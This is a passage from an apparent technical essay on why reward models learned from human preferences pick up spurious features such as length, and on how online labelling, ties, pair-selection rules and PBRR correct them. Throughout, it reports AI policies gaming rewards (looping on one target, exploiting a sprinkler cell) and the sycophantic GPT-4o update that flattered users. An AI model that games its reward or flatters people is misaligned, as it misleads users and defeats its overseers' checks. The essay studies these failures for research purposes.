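The experiments used simulated control tasks, with the learner's previous action added to its inputs as a spurious cue. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the method identified the true causes with fewer than 20 queries, while DAgger needed hundreds to earn similar rewards. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the method needed fewer than 150 queries and DAgger needed tens of thousands. Labels on the learner's own behaviour could therefore repair the policy, but most of DAgger's labels went to states that did little to separate the hypotheses.

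Expert queries did not work on Atari video games, but running the masked policies and seeing which scored best did. In Pong, this raised the score from −4.0 to 11.6, close to the 12.3 of a comparable policy that never saw the spurious cue. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. This is a problem for preference learning, which people use mainly when they have no score to consult.

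A preference label also carries less information than an expert's action. In DAgger, the expert gives the right action and the policy learns it directly. A labeller says only which of two answers is better, and that correction reaches the policy only through the reward model and further policy training. Disagreement between reward models that fit the same data can still show where a label would be useful. In the quality-and-length example, the three pairs of weights that fit the offline data score the padded answer −2, +2 and +6 relative to the plain one, so a single comparison of the two answers separates them well.

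### Is static data the real problem?

A more general argument, made when GPT-3 was a leading language model, is that training on a fixed dataset leaves models causally confused however large the dataset gets. In its example, someone wearing shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time in sunny weather and 25% of the time otherwise, and the model has data on clothes but not weather. In a place where 80% of shorts-wearing days are sunny, the right prediction from shorts alone is 77%. In a place where only 20% are sunny, it is 38%. Pooling data from both places gives a figure that is wrong in each. Persuading people to put on shorts also wouldn't sell more ice cream.

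When a model trained by prediction is used for control, its actions can produce situations that the training data did not cover. Proponents of this argument list online fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning from human preferences, among the possible remedies. They are unsure whether fine-tuning can override the spurious correlations that a model learned earlier, and consider this the most important uncertainty in their case. They also worry that a system's actions could change its situation so quickly that it does serious damage before anyone can retrain it.

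One reply is that static data contain a lot of information about causes. People write about experiments, mechanisms and the difference between correlation and causation. Most of what any one person knows about science comes from reading, and a model could learn causal reasoning the same way. The proponents agreed that models would learn to imitate such reasoning, but doubted that they would apply it robustly.

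Another reply rests on evidence that trained networks already contain features free of the confusion, and that retraining only the last layer is enough to use them. If this holds for reward models, a modest number of corrective pairs from online labelling could shift the weights without having to teach the network to recognise quality. The two-weight example would also be less of an oversimplification.

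In a third exchange, a critic asked why a confused model could not fail at the start of fine-tuning, learn from the failure and stop being confused. The reply was that more training of the same kind may teach the model the spurious correlations in the new data, so that it does well only until the data changes again. The politeness example shows how this could happen. After the first round, the reward model fits every label, old and new, but is more wrong about politeness than before.

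*Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* also holds that a model which interacts with the world needs to predict the consequences of its own actions, but it draws the more hopeful conclusion that learning from ongoing interaction should produce further gains.

The argument for online labels is strongest when a cause is hidden. The labels do not reveal that cause, but they keep the training data close to the policy's current behaviour, so the reward model's predictions are about right on average for that behaviour until the policy changes again. In the quality-and-length example nothing is hidden, and a fixed dataset with some pairs that separate quality from length would have worked just as well. Online labelling still has a practical advantage, because developers may not know before training which of these pairs are missing, and the policy's behaviour reveals some of them.

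### Corrective labels compared with ties

Ties would also solve the example. A pair of equally good answers, one of them three units longer, forces the weight on length to 0, and the old pairs then raise the weight on quality to 2. The researchers who proposed tie training have compared it with pairs that target a known spurious feature, in which the better answer has less of that feature. They acknowledge that targeted pairs shrink the spurious weight faster per example, but object that these pairs have no natural stopping point, so too many of them can push the weight below zero and make the model penalize length.

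How far this applies to corrective labels depends on whether the labels are one-sided. The table shows the average push against the longer answer's features for three kinds of pair, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The second column is for labellers who choose the longer, worse answer 12% of the time, as in the example, and the third is for pairs that always get the same label.

| Model's score gap in favour of the longer answer | Tie, random labels | Corrective pair, labellers' real choices | Corrective pair, always the same label |
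|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.12 |
| −4 | −0.48 | −0.10 | 0.02 |

A negative number means that the pair pushes in the opposite direction. Ties stop pushing when the gap reaches 0, and corrective pairs with real choices stop when it reaches the labellers' own gap, which is −2 here. Pairs that always carry the same label never quite stop pushing.

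The table also qualifies the claim that ties nearly match aimed pairs when the spurious weight is large. The claim holds if each tie enters the data twice, once with each answer as the winner. But per label, a tie's push levels off at half that of an aimed pair. The difference is greatest when the spurious weight is already small, where it matters least.

In the example, if engineers keep the old pairs and labellers judge quality alone, the best-fitting weight on length is exactly 0, even with ten times as many labels. The weight may dip slightly below zero during training, before the old pairs have restored the sum, and a small sample may put it on either side of zero. But nothing consistently pushes the weight below zero.

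A small change in the procedure can create a bias against length. Suppose someone treats the 12% of choices that favour the padded answer as mistakes and deletes them. The old pairs still hold the sum of the weights at 2, but fitting the new ones keeps pushing the padded answer's reward further below the other answer's. When it is 6 below, the weights are 3 for quality and −1 for length, and only the penalty on large weights stops them from going further. Moya and colleagues give a similar warning about ties, where always naming the same kind of answer as the winner introduces a bias. Labellers who are tired of padding could cause a milder version of the same effect. If they reject the padded answer 98% of the time, the fitted weights are about 2.5 and −0.5, and an answer that is one unit better but six units longer loses to the shorter one.

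Dropping the old pairs causes overshoot even when every label is fair. A reward model that starts with a weight of 1 on both quality and length, and trains only on the new comparison, ends with 1.4 on quality and −0.2 on length. It then predicts the new labels perfectly but the old ones less well than before. If it trains only on ties instead, it ends with 1 on quality and 0 on length. The quality weight is too small, but length has no effect, so ties are safer when fine-tuning on new data alone. When Tien and colleagues tried the loop, they added the new pairs to the old ones and compared each new recording with both the offline recordings and the other new ones.

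With two spurious features, the correction can overshoot even when the labels are fair and the old pairs are still there, as happened when the weight on length reached −0.23. Ties are only partly better. A tie between answers that differ only in length brings the weight on length to exactly 0, but it raises the weight on politeness from 0.67 to 1, a larger increase than the corrective labels caused. If the longer answer in the tie is also more polite by the same amount, both weights go to 0.

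If a correction for length bias goes too far and the reward starts to penalise length, further rounds of labelling can reverse it. The policy will start to cut its answers short, and labellers who judge quality will prefer the longer answer wherever the cut removed something useful. Those labels raise the weight on length again. This correction does not happen with a batch of pairs prepared in advance to counter the bias, or with a loop in which a rule always labels the shorter answer as better, since every round of that loop would repeat the same error.

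Someone has to identify a spurious feature before they can write preference pairs aimed at it. Corrective labels from the online loop do not require this, because the policy reveals the feature by exploiting it. Ties do not require it either, and they can remove a spurious weight before the policy has produced any padded answers. The loop, however, can correct the weight only after the policy has started to act on it.

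## Which behaviour reaches the labeller

In the quality-and-length example, every labeller compared a padded answer with a plain one. In a real loop, some rule has to select each pair from all the behaviour the policies have produced, and the label can correct the weight on length only if the pair carries information about that weight.

### What each kind of pair determines

Suppose the policy now pads every answer by three units, and the loop draws both answers in each pair from the current policy. The two answers are then equally long. If one is a unit better, labellers choose it 88% of the time, so the weight on quality must be 2. Length cancels out of the score gap, so any weight on length fits these labels equally well. A reward model that starts with a weight of 1 on each feature and trains on these pairs alone ends with 2 on quality and 1 on length, so it would still score a padded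 answer above a plain one.

Pooling the new pairs with the offline ones changes this. The offline pairs require the weights on quality and length to sum to 2, so if the weight on quality is 2, the weight on length is 0. This holds even though no labeller has compared a long, bad answer with a short, good one. If the two answers in each new pair are also equally polite, the method avoids the earlier problem with politeness too. With the weight on quality fixed at 2, the weights on length and politeness must sum to 0, and a light penalty on large weights sets both to 0.

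This indirect route works because the score is a single weighted sum. A neural network could learn the right weight on quality among padded answers, keep a different weight for short answers, and add a fixed bonus to anything padded. Comparisons between two padded answers cannot reveal this bonus because both answers receive it.

When a current answer is compared with an older one, from the offline data or an earlier round, only the current answer is padded. This matches the corrective pair in the example, but that pair relied on the older answer being better. Suppose the policy has also improved in other ways, so its padded answer is one unit better than the old one and three units longer. Labellers choose the padded answer 88% of the time, while the faulty reward model predicts 98%. The labels still correct the model, but the average push on the weights is about 0.10, compared with 0.76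 when the padded answer was worse. If labellers never made mistakes, they would choose the padded answer every time, and the pair would push the weight on length slightly up.

A reference policy is an earlier or trusted policy that continues to supply the other response in each pair. It provides the same contrast as old samples and has the same weakness once the current policy performs better than it does.

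### Rare behaviour and universal behaviour

The chance that a pair contains one padded and one unpadded answer depends on how common padding is. If the current policy pads a share p of its answers, two samples from it differ in padding with probability 2p(1 − p). A sample from the current policy and one from a reference policy that never pads differ with probability p.

| Share of current answers padded | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
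|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two current samples differ | 2% | 18% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| Current and reference samples differ | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Pairs of samples from the current policy are most useful while a habit such as padding is spreading. If policy training between two labelling rounds raises the share of padded answers from 1% to 99%, labellers will see few pairs in either round that contrast a padded answer with an unpadded one. Comparisons between current samples and samples from the reference policy become more informative as the habit spreads.

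A small budget can miss rare behaviour under either scheme. In 100 pairs of current samples, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of answers has a 13% chance of not appearing, and one that occurs in 0.1% has an 82% chance. Training partly corrects this, because a behaviour that the reward model overrates becomes common as the policy trains. This helps less if the behaviour occurs only on unusual prompts, because it can appear in every answer to those prompts and still make up a tiny share of the samples.

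*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives an extreme case. A policy always takes the same one of n actions because its reward function overrates that action. Only a comparison that includes the overrated action can fix the reward. Drawing two actions at random takes n/2 comparisons on average to include it, or 500 if there are 1,000 actions, while always including the current policy's choice takes one.

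### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for rules that pick the most informative pairs. A common one uses an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same job. Each model predicts which of two behaviours a labeller would prefer, and the loop sends out the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used disagreement to lower the policy's reward instead. They trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and subtracted a multiple of the variance in the models' scores.

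In the quality-and-length example, the rule can work well if the ensemble includes all three pairs of weights that fit the offline data. Those members disagree more when comparing the padded answer with the plain one than when comparing two equally long answers one unit apart in quality, so the rule picks the first comparison.

But training may not produce such different members. With the light penalty on large weights, the best fit sets both weights to 1 whatever the seed. Every member then gives the padded answer the same 88% chance, so the rule does not request a label. Without the penalty, the members differ only as much as their random starting weights did, because training on the offline data doesn't change the difference between the two weights.

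Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the members' scores can get around this. Write each member's score as the true quality plus an error. Adding any amount to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores as they were, so the scores cannot distinguish a good answer from one that all members overrate equally. If the error consists of a shared part c and an independent part u for each of J members, then

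variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among ensemble members does not depend on the error they share. With five members, a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1 give an error variance of 1.02 and a disagreement of 0.08. With no shared error and an individual variance of 1, the error variance is only 0.2 but the disagreement is 0.8. A rule that selects pairs by disagreement would request labels for the second ensemble's harmless errors and skip the first ensemble's serious ones, even though detecting a shared error takes outside evidence such as a human label.

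Language reward models share errors. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from five separately pretrained language models. Members with different pretraining disagreed more than members that differed only in their final training, and averaging them produced better policies, but some errors remained. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were. On a summarisation task, the policy's summaries doubled in length. The researchers suggest that disagreement among members reflects uncertainty about close calls but understates it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They used the ensemble as a reward, not to select queries, but a rule that selected queries by disagreement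 would have had the same problem.

Adding other kinds of judges may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluator models at first improved on school mathematics problems. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

Choosing pairs by disagreement can also send the labeller the wrong behaviour, because it takes no account of what the policy is doing now. Many robot-learning systems store past behaviour and draw pairs from all of it. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the pairs selected using an ensemble while an agent learned to cross a square to a goal. Most showed places that the policy no longer visited. They instead drew random pairs from the most recent behaviour, usually the last ten recordings,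 and used a single reward model. Together with two other changes to training, this beat two disagreement-based methods on all six simulated movement tasks. Drawing even 20% of the pairs from the whole store made the results worse. The experiment shows that labels on recent behaviour improve the policy, but it does not show that they remove a particular error, because the tasks had no planted spurious feature.

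For language models, the evidence on selection rules is mixed. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which ensemble selection did no better than random selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested one selection strategy in online DPO, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and also found little or no benefit, partly because the policy's own samples were already varied. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, however, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) favoured pairs with a large predicted gap in quality and matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead recommends pairs that are almost tied.

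Both rules could repair the example. The faulty reward model predicts a gap of 2 between the padded and plain answers, so a rule that looks for large gaps may select them. It predicts a tie when one answer is a unit longer and a unit worse than the other, so the other rule may select that pair. Labellers would reject the longer answer 88% of the time, which would also set the weight on length to 0. Either rule needs candidates in which greater length doesn't always come with higher quality, and the choice of rule may matter less than where the candidates come from.

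### Searching a fixed pool

Chen and colleagues tested how much selection can help without any new behaviour. Their benchmark, Confusing Minigrid, has six tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid. Three (Empty, Dynamic Obstacles and Lava) include the glass of water whose stillness correlates with reaching the goal. In the other three, the goal cell, the position of a door or the colour of a key follows a pattern about 90% of the time in training, and the pattern disappears in testing.

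Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC) keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the recording whose place in the ranking would most reduce uncertainty about the reward model, then asks the labeller to compare it with others on the list until its place is clear. Recordings that the labeller considers equally good share a place. Once a recording has been placed, the method infers further preferences without more queries, so if A beats B and B beats C, it adds the label that A beats C. On one task, 600 queries produced 791 distinct preferences with IMPEC and 594 with random pairing.

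The table shows returns under the true reward, averaged over five seeds. In the simpler tasks, each method had 300 queries. IMPEC used half of them on random pairs and half on ranking. The middle column is for a method that selects single pairs by information gain and keeps no ranking.

| Task | Random pairs | Information gain only | IMPEC | p-value, IMPEC against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
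| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

IMPEC beat random pairs on every task, but only one result was significant at the 0.05 level. In Lava, the standard deviation fell from 12.83 to 1.97 because fewer runs learned the spurious goal. A comparison with 25 seeds also favoured IMPEC, with 2 failed runs against 6 for random pairs, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). Six runs failed when IMPEC used information gain without ranking, and 4 failed when it ranked randomly chosen recordings. Ranking seems to contribute at least as much to the improvement as choosing informative queries.

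When Chen and colleagues gave the random method more data, its spread fell to IMPEC's level only at 1,500 pairs. They describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only IMPEC's 150 initial pairs. The random method used five times as many queries to the labeller as IMPEC did. The labels in these tests had little noise, and the researchers expect IMPEC to be sensitive to noise. One wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong place, and the labels derived from that placement then repeat the mistake.

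The pool came from three stages of an agent's training, one of them almost random, and at most 10% of the recordings had low returns. An almost random agent sometimes stands still away from the goal, so the pool probably contained a few recordings of still water without success for a selection rule to find. IMPEC made better use of such recordings. It never collected labels on the policy that the finished reward produced, and Chen and colleagues did not compare it with a method that did. If the pool had lacked these recordings, as the Reacher recordings lacked an arm spinning at full speed, no selection rule could have found the missing comparison.

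Another way to choose queries from a fixed pool is to focus on behaviour relevant to the best policy. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing queries by disagreement about rewards wastes labels on situations the best policy would never enter. They train a value function, which estimates long-run reward, from each of several reward models, and query the two recordings whose difference in value the functions disagree about most. They report strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten queries. This brings the choice of labels closer to the policy's future behaviour, but the method still relies on disagreement and can only choose from recordings in the pool.

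### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a reference policy to supply the contrast. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts from a reward function that a person has written by hand and adds a learned correction g, a neural network that scores each step of behaviour:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the repaired reward. It then samples k recordings from this policy and k from the reference policy, gets a label for each of the k² pairs with one recording from each group, and refits g from scratch on all labels collected so far.

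An ordinary preference loss depends only on the score gap, so it leaves open how to close a wrong one. If a padded answer scores 2 above a plain one and should score 2 below, lowering the padded answer by 4 and raising the plain one by 4 fit the label equally well. PBRR adds two penalties to favour the first option:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over pairs that the hand-written reward ranked correctly + λ₂ × average of g(winner)² over pairs that it ranked wrongly

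The λ₁ penalty discourages changes where the original reward already matched the labeller's preference. The λ₂ penalty discourages raising the reward of the preferred behaviour, so the correction mainly lowers the reward of the rejected one. Both weights are 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so they shrink as that number grows.

This choice affects what the policy tries next. In one test task, an agent should water all the tomatoes in a grid, but the reference policy waters only three. With the ordinary loss, g raised the reward for the reference policy's steps, and the new policy copied them and ignored the other tomatoes. Lowering the reward for the rejected behaviour instead leaves untried options attractive to the policy.

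The researchers used four tasks with known flaws in the hand-written reward:

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the policy does | Labels per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | A sprinkler cell makes dry tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed, not short journeys | Blocks the motorway on-ramp | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts cost before health | Saves money at the patient's expense | 1,521 |
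| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | 6,241 |

The main online baseline learned a reward from scratch. It chose pairs by disagreement among five reward models, from a pool of both current and reference recordings. After two rounds, PBRR's policies had substantially higher true returns than the baseline's on every task except traffic, where the two were level. Two rounds took 722 labels on the tomato grid and 12,482 on the pandemic task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran three seeds, then later extended the comparison to nine. On every task but traffic, PBRR beat each preference-learning baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least one round, and no baseline significantly beat it once labelling had begun.

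On the tomato grid, the online baseline remained causally confused despite correct labels on its current behaviour. After 1,800 labels, it had seen many pairs in which the agent that entered more tomato cells was preferred. It learned to reward entering a tomato cell, whereas the true reward counts only the first visit to each. The resulting policy stayed in one tomato cell and repeatedly collected the learned reward. Performance rose and then fell again in later rounds, so the loop kept correcting the reward without settling on the right one.

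Another baseline, residual reward modelling, also added a correction to the hand-written reward but compared current recordings only with each other. On the tomato grid, every recording showed the agent heading for the sprinkler. The preferred recordings passed more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those few tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Both recordings in every pair received the sprinkler's bonus, much as two equally long answers both contain padding.

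PBRR differs from its baselines in several ways, so ablations are needed to isolate the effect of the choice of pairs. Residual reward modelling with PBRR's loss was still less data-efficient than PBRR, except in traffic, which suggests that comparison with the reference policy matters apart from the loss. Replacing half of PBRR's pairs with pairs of current samples slowed early progress on the tomato grid and the pandemic task and lowered later returns in insulin dosing, although this variant eventually did better on the pandemic task. With the ordinary loss, PBRR was less stable and had lower returns on all four tasks. Removing just one of the two penalties hurt performance only on the pandemic and insulin tasks.

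The reference policy does not have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that the important factor is how its behaviour covers the possibilities relative to the current policy's. This fits the tasks, where the flawed policies behaved badly enough for crude alternatives to be a useful contrast. The researchers also prove that, given noiseless labels on all pairs of recordings the two policies can produce, the current policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing between rounds.

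That guarantee covers only performance up to the reference policy's level, and the method can stop improving the policy once it passes that level. In a small example from the paper, one correction moves the policy to an action that is better than the reference's but not the best available. Labellers then prefer the current policy, the hand-written reward matches their preferences, and the λ₁ penalty discourages any further change. A policy that pads its answers but still beats the reference could get stuck in the same way and keep padding. Using a stronger reference policy, or having labellers compare some pairs of samples from the current policy, might restart the correction.

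Each round also examines less behaviour than the number of labels suggests. The 361 labels on the tomato grid cover only 19 recordings from the current policy. If 1% of the policy's recordings showed a fault, a round would have a 17% chance of including at least one that did.

The PBRR experiments test whether a mostly sensible reward can be repaired. The reward's initial errors came from a person's misjudgement, not from correlations in preference data. When the researchers replaced the hand-written reward with a random network, the method did not reach near-optimal performance on the tomato grid. In insulin dosing, the repaired reward also failed when a new policy trained on it for much longer than the policies in the loop had, so labels on the earlier policies' behaviour had not covered the behaviour that longer training would produce.

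A program supplied all the labels by comparing the true rewards of whole recordings, with some random noise. Doubling the noise lowered performance on the tomato grid. A pair that had been labelled correctly 90% of the time was then labelled correctly 75% of the time. The program could always take the sprinkler's deception into account, but a person watching the same recording might see only tomatoes that looked watered.

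## Whether labellers notice and object

Unlike a program that labels answers using the true reward, people may miss what is wrong with an answer, or may like a feature that developers want to remove. In both cases, they will not supply the corrective labels that the loop depends on.

### A labeller who likes length

Suppose that the labellers in the quality-and-length example still give quality a weight of 2, but give length a weight of b instead of 0. In the offline pairs, where the better answer is one unit better and one unit longer, the score gap is now 2 + b. The padded answer is three units longer and one unit worse than the plain one, so labellers score it 3b − 2 higher. The reward model has to satisfy

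weight on quality + weight on length = 2 + b

−(weight on quality) + 3 × (weight on length) = 3b − 2

Adding the equations gives 4 × (weight on length) = 4b. The loop therefore converges to a weight of b on length and 2 on quality. Once b exceeds 2/3, the labellers prefer the padded answer.

| Labellers' weight on length (b) | How often they choose the padded answer | Reward model's weight on length, offline pairs only | Weight on length after online labels | Odds of padding after policy training, multiplied by |
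|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 25% | 1.15 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 2/3 | 50% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.5 | 1 | 2.7 |

(The last column assumes a drift penalty with β = 1.)

With b = 1, online labels still lower the weight on length, from 1.5 to 1. But the padded answer still scores higher, so the policy keeps padding. In the next round, labellers will prefer answers with even more padding, as long as the extra padding lowers quality no more than before.

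Online labels can also raise the weight. Suppose careful experts have compared enough varied answers to bring the weight to 0, and the developers then switch to hurried users whose b is 1. Refitting will pull the weight towards 1.

The threshold of 2/3 applies only to this padded answer. Labellers prefer L extra units of length that lower quality by Q units whenever bL is greater than 2Q, so even labellers with a small b prefer padding that lowers quality little enough. If the loss of quality grows with the square of the padding, three units of padding lower quality by 1 and one unit lowers it by 1/9. Labellers with b = 0.3 then reject three units of padding 75% of the time but slightly prefer one unit. The loop would reduce the padding to about 0.7 units, the amount these labellers most prefer, and keep it there.

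### Faults that people see

Online labels are most likely to correct behaviour that looks bad to anyone, because labellers who recognise it can reject it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) gives two older examples of such behaviour. A policy rewarded for word overlap with reference summaries wrote summaries that people could barely read, and a boat in a video game circled to hit the same target repeatedly.

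Labellers who object for the right reason may still have to do so many times before the reward model learns to use the right feature. Stating the reason can shorten this process. Hwang et al. tested this on simulated tasks where a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour during training (red for picking up, blue for placing), and the colours were swapped for the test.

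Their method converts each clip of behaviour into a vector and uses a language model to convert the reason, "the cube is larger", into a vector too. It splits the clip's vector into a part parallel to the reason's vector and a remainder perpendicular to it. Training makes the parallel part explain the preference. In the stricter of two versions, training also pushes the remainder to add the same reward to both clips, so that colour cannot decide the comparison.

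With the colours swapped, a reward model trained on picking alone chose the right clip 54% of the time. Pooling the picking and placing data raised this to 60%, and adding reasons with the stricter version raised it to 82%. On placing, the three figures were 83%, 82% and 94%. The advantage was less consistent with four tasks, and on pulling the method did worse than pooling without reasons (86% against 91%). Removing the constraint on the remainder cut average accuracy in the two-task test from 87% to 73%, so the reasons alone did not produce the gain.

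Labellers would not have to explain every choice. When only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason, accuracy on picking was still 78%. Doubling the comparisons per task to 2,000, all with reasons, raised accuracy to 91%. Methods without the split gained little from the extra data.

A program wrote all these reasons, and they were always true. People's reasons would help less when their judgement is wrong. Someone who likes long answers may sincerely write that the longer one is "more thorough", and a reward model trained to treat that reason as correct will learn the bias faster.

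Some habits are hard to object to in a single comparison, even when they are easy to see. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, a safety researcher at OpenAI asked colleagues to count the words "goblin" and "gremlin" as part of a study of ChatGPT's verbal habits. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of a "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal happened to favour creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

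OpenAI said one goblin in an answer could be "harmless, even charming", and a labeller comparing two answers would have little reason to mark it down. The problem was how often goblins appeared, which a labeller can't see from a single pair. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed its goblins as soon as they began testing it. Counting features across many answers in each round would catch such habits earlier than pairwise labels can.

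### Agreement that people like

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. It is the best-studied spurious feature that labellers may reward.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for sycophantic answers in 15,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset made by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a model to predict the labellers' choices from these features. The model predicted the choice correctly in 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer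 more likely to be chosen.

No feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were held fixed. Moving from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, so a bias of this size changes the outcome only of close comparisons. A policy can still exploit the bias wherever agreeing causes little loss of quality that labellers can see.

Sharma and colleagues then asked whether more human labels would fix the problem. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated answers that either corrected the user or agreed persuasively. They generated 4,096 agreeing answers for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, to make it as convincing as possible. Crowd-workers without internet access usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude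 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

The crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions, and a user who does might be easier to please. But most policies would need a lot of training to produce flattery as good as the best of 4,096 attempts.

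Later work suggests that the bias depends heavily on who is labelling. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grades covered HH-RLHF, votes by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

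| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is justified because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on such data can still learn a general link between agreement and reward. Online labels could break this ordinary spurious correlation once the policy starts agreeing with false claims. On these figures, Community Alignment's annotators would slightly favour the less agreeable answer to an invalid moral claim, while Chatbot Arena's voters would often choose the more agreeable one and so strengthen the link. The table cannot provide a value for b, because the margins do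 not control for other qualities of the answers and the researchers did not train a model on the data.

Even a fixed bias in the labels can affect different policies differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira et al., 2026) shows that the direction of drift depends on how agreement varies with the learned reward across the starting policy's answers. To a first approximation, agreement spreads if agreeing answers score higher on average than the others, which may be partly because they are better in other ways. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that shifts with the labeller's state, which would make b vary between batches.

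### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. In terms of the example, the company mixed in labels from people with a larger b.

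OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. Automated evaluations looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, ratings and usage figures suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because users had responded well. A trial based on users' preferences cannot expose a fault that users like, so this one gave no independent check on the new reward signal.

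OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the first weekend after release, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it, probably because each rating covered one pleasant answer, while complaints came from people who had seen the behaviour repeatedly. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

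This was not a controlled test of online preference learning, because OpenAI made several changes at once and has not published what each contributed. It still shows that ratings from real users can push a policy towards a spurious feature, and that people outside the rating process may have to notice the problem.

### Replacing or training the labeller

AI judges do not tire, but their instructions can be biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores that an AI judge gave to the model's current answers. They had another model write the judge's grading rules from a single value, such as supportiveness or social harmony. The prompts for these rules did not mention sycophancy, but one set of rules included an instruction to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

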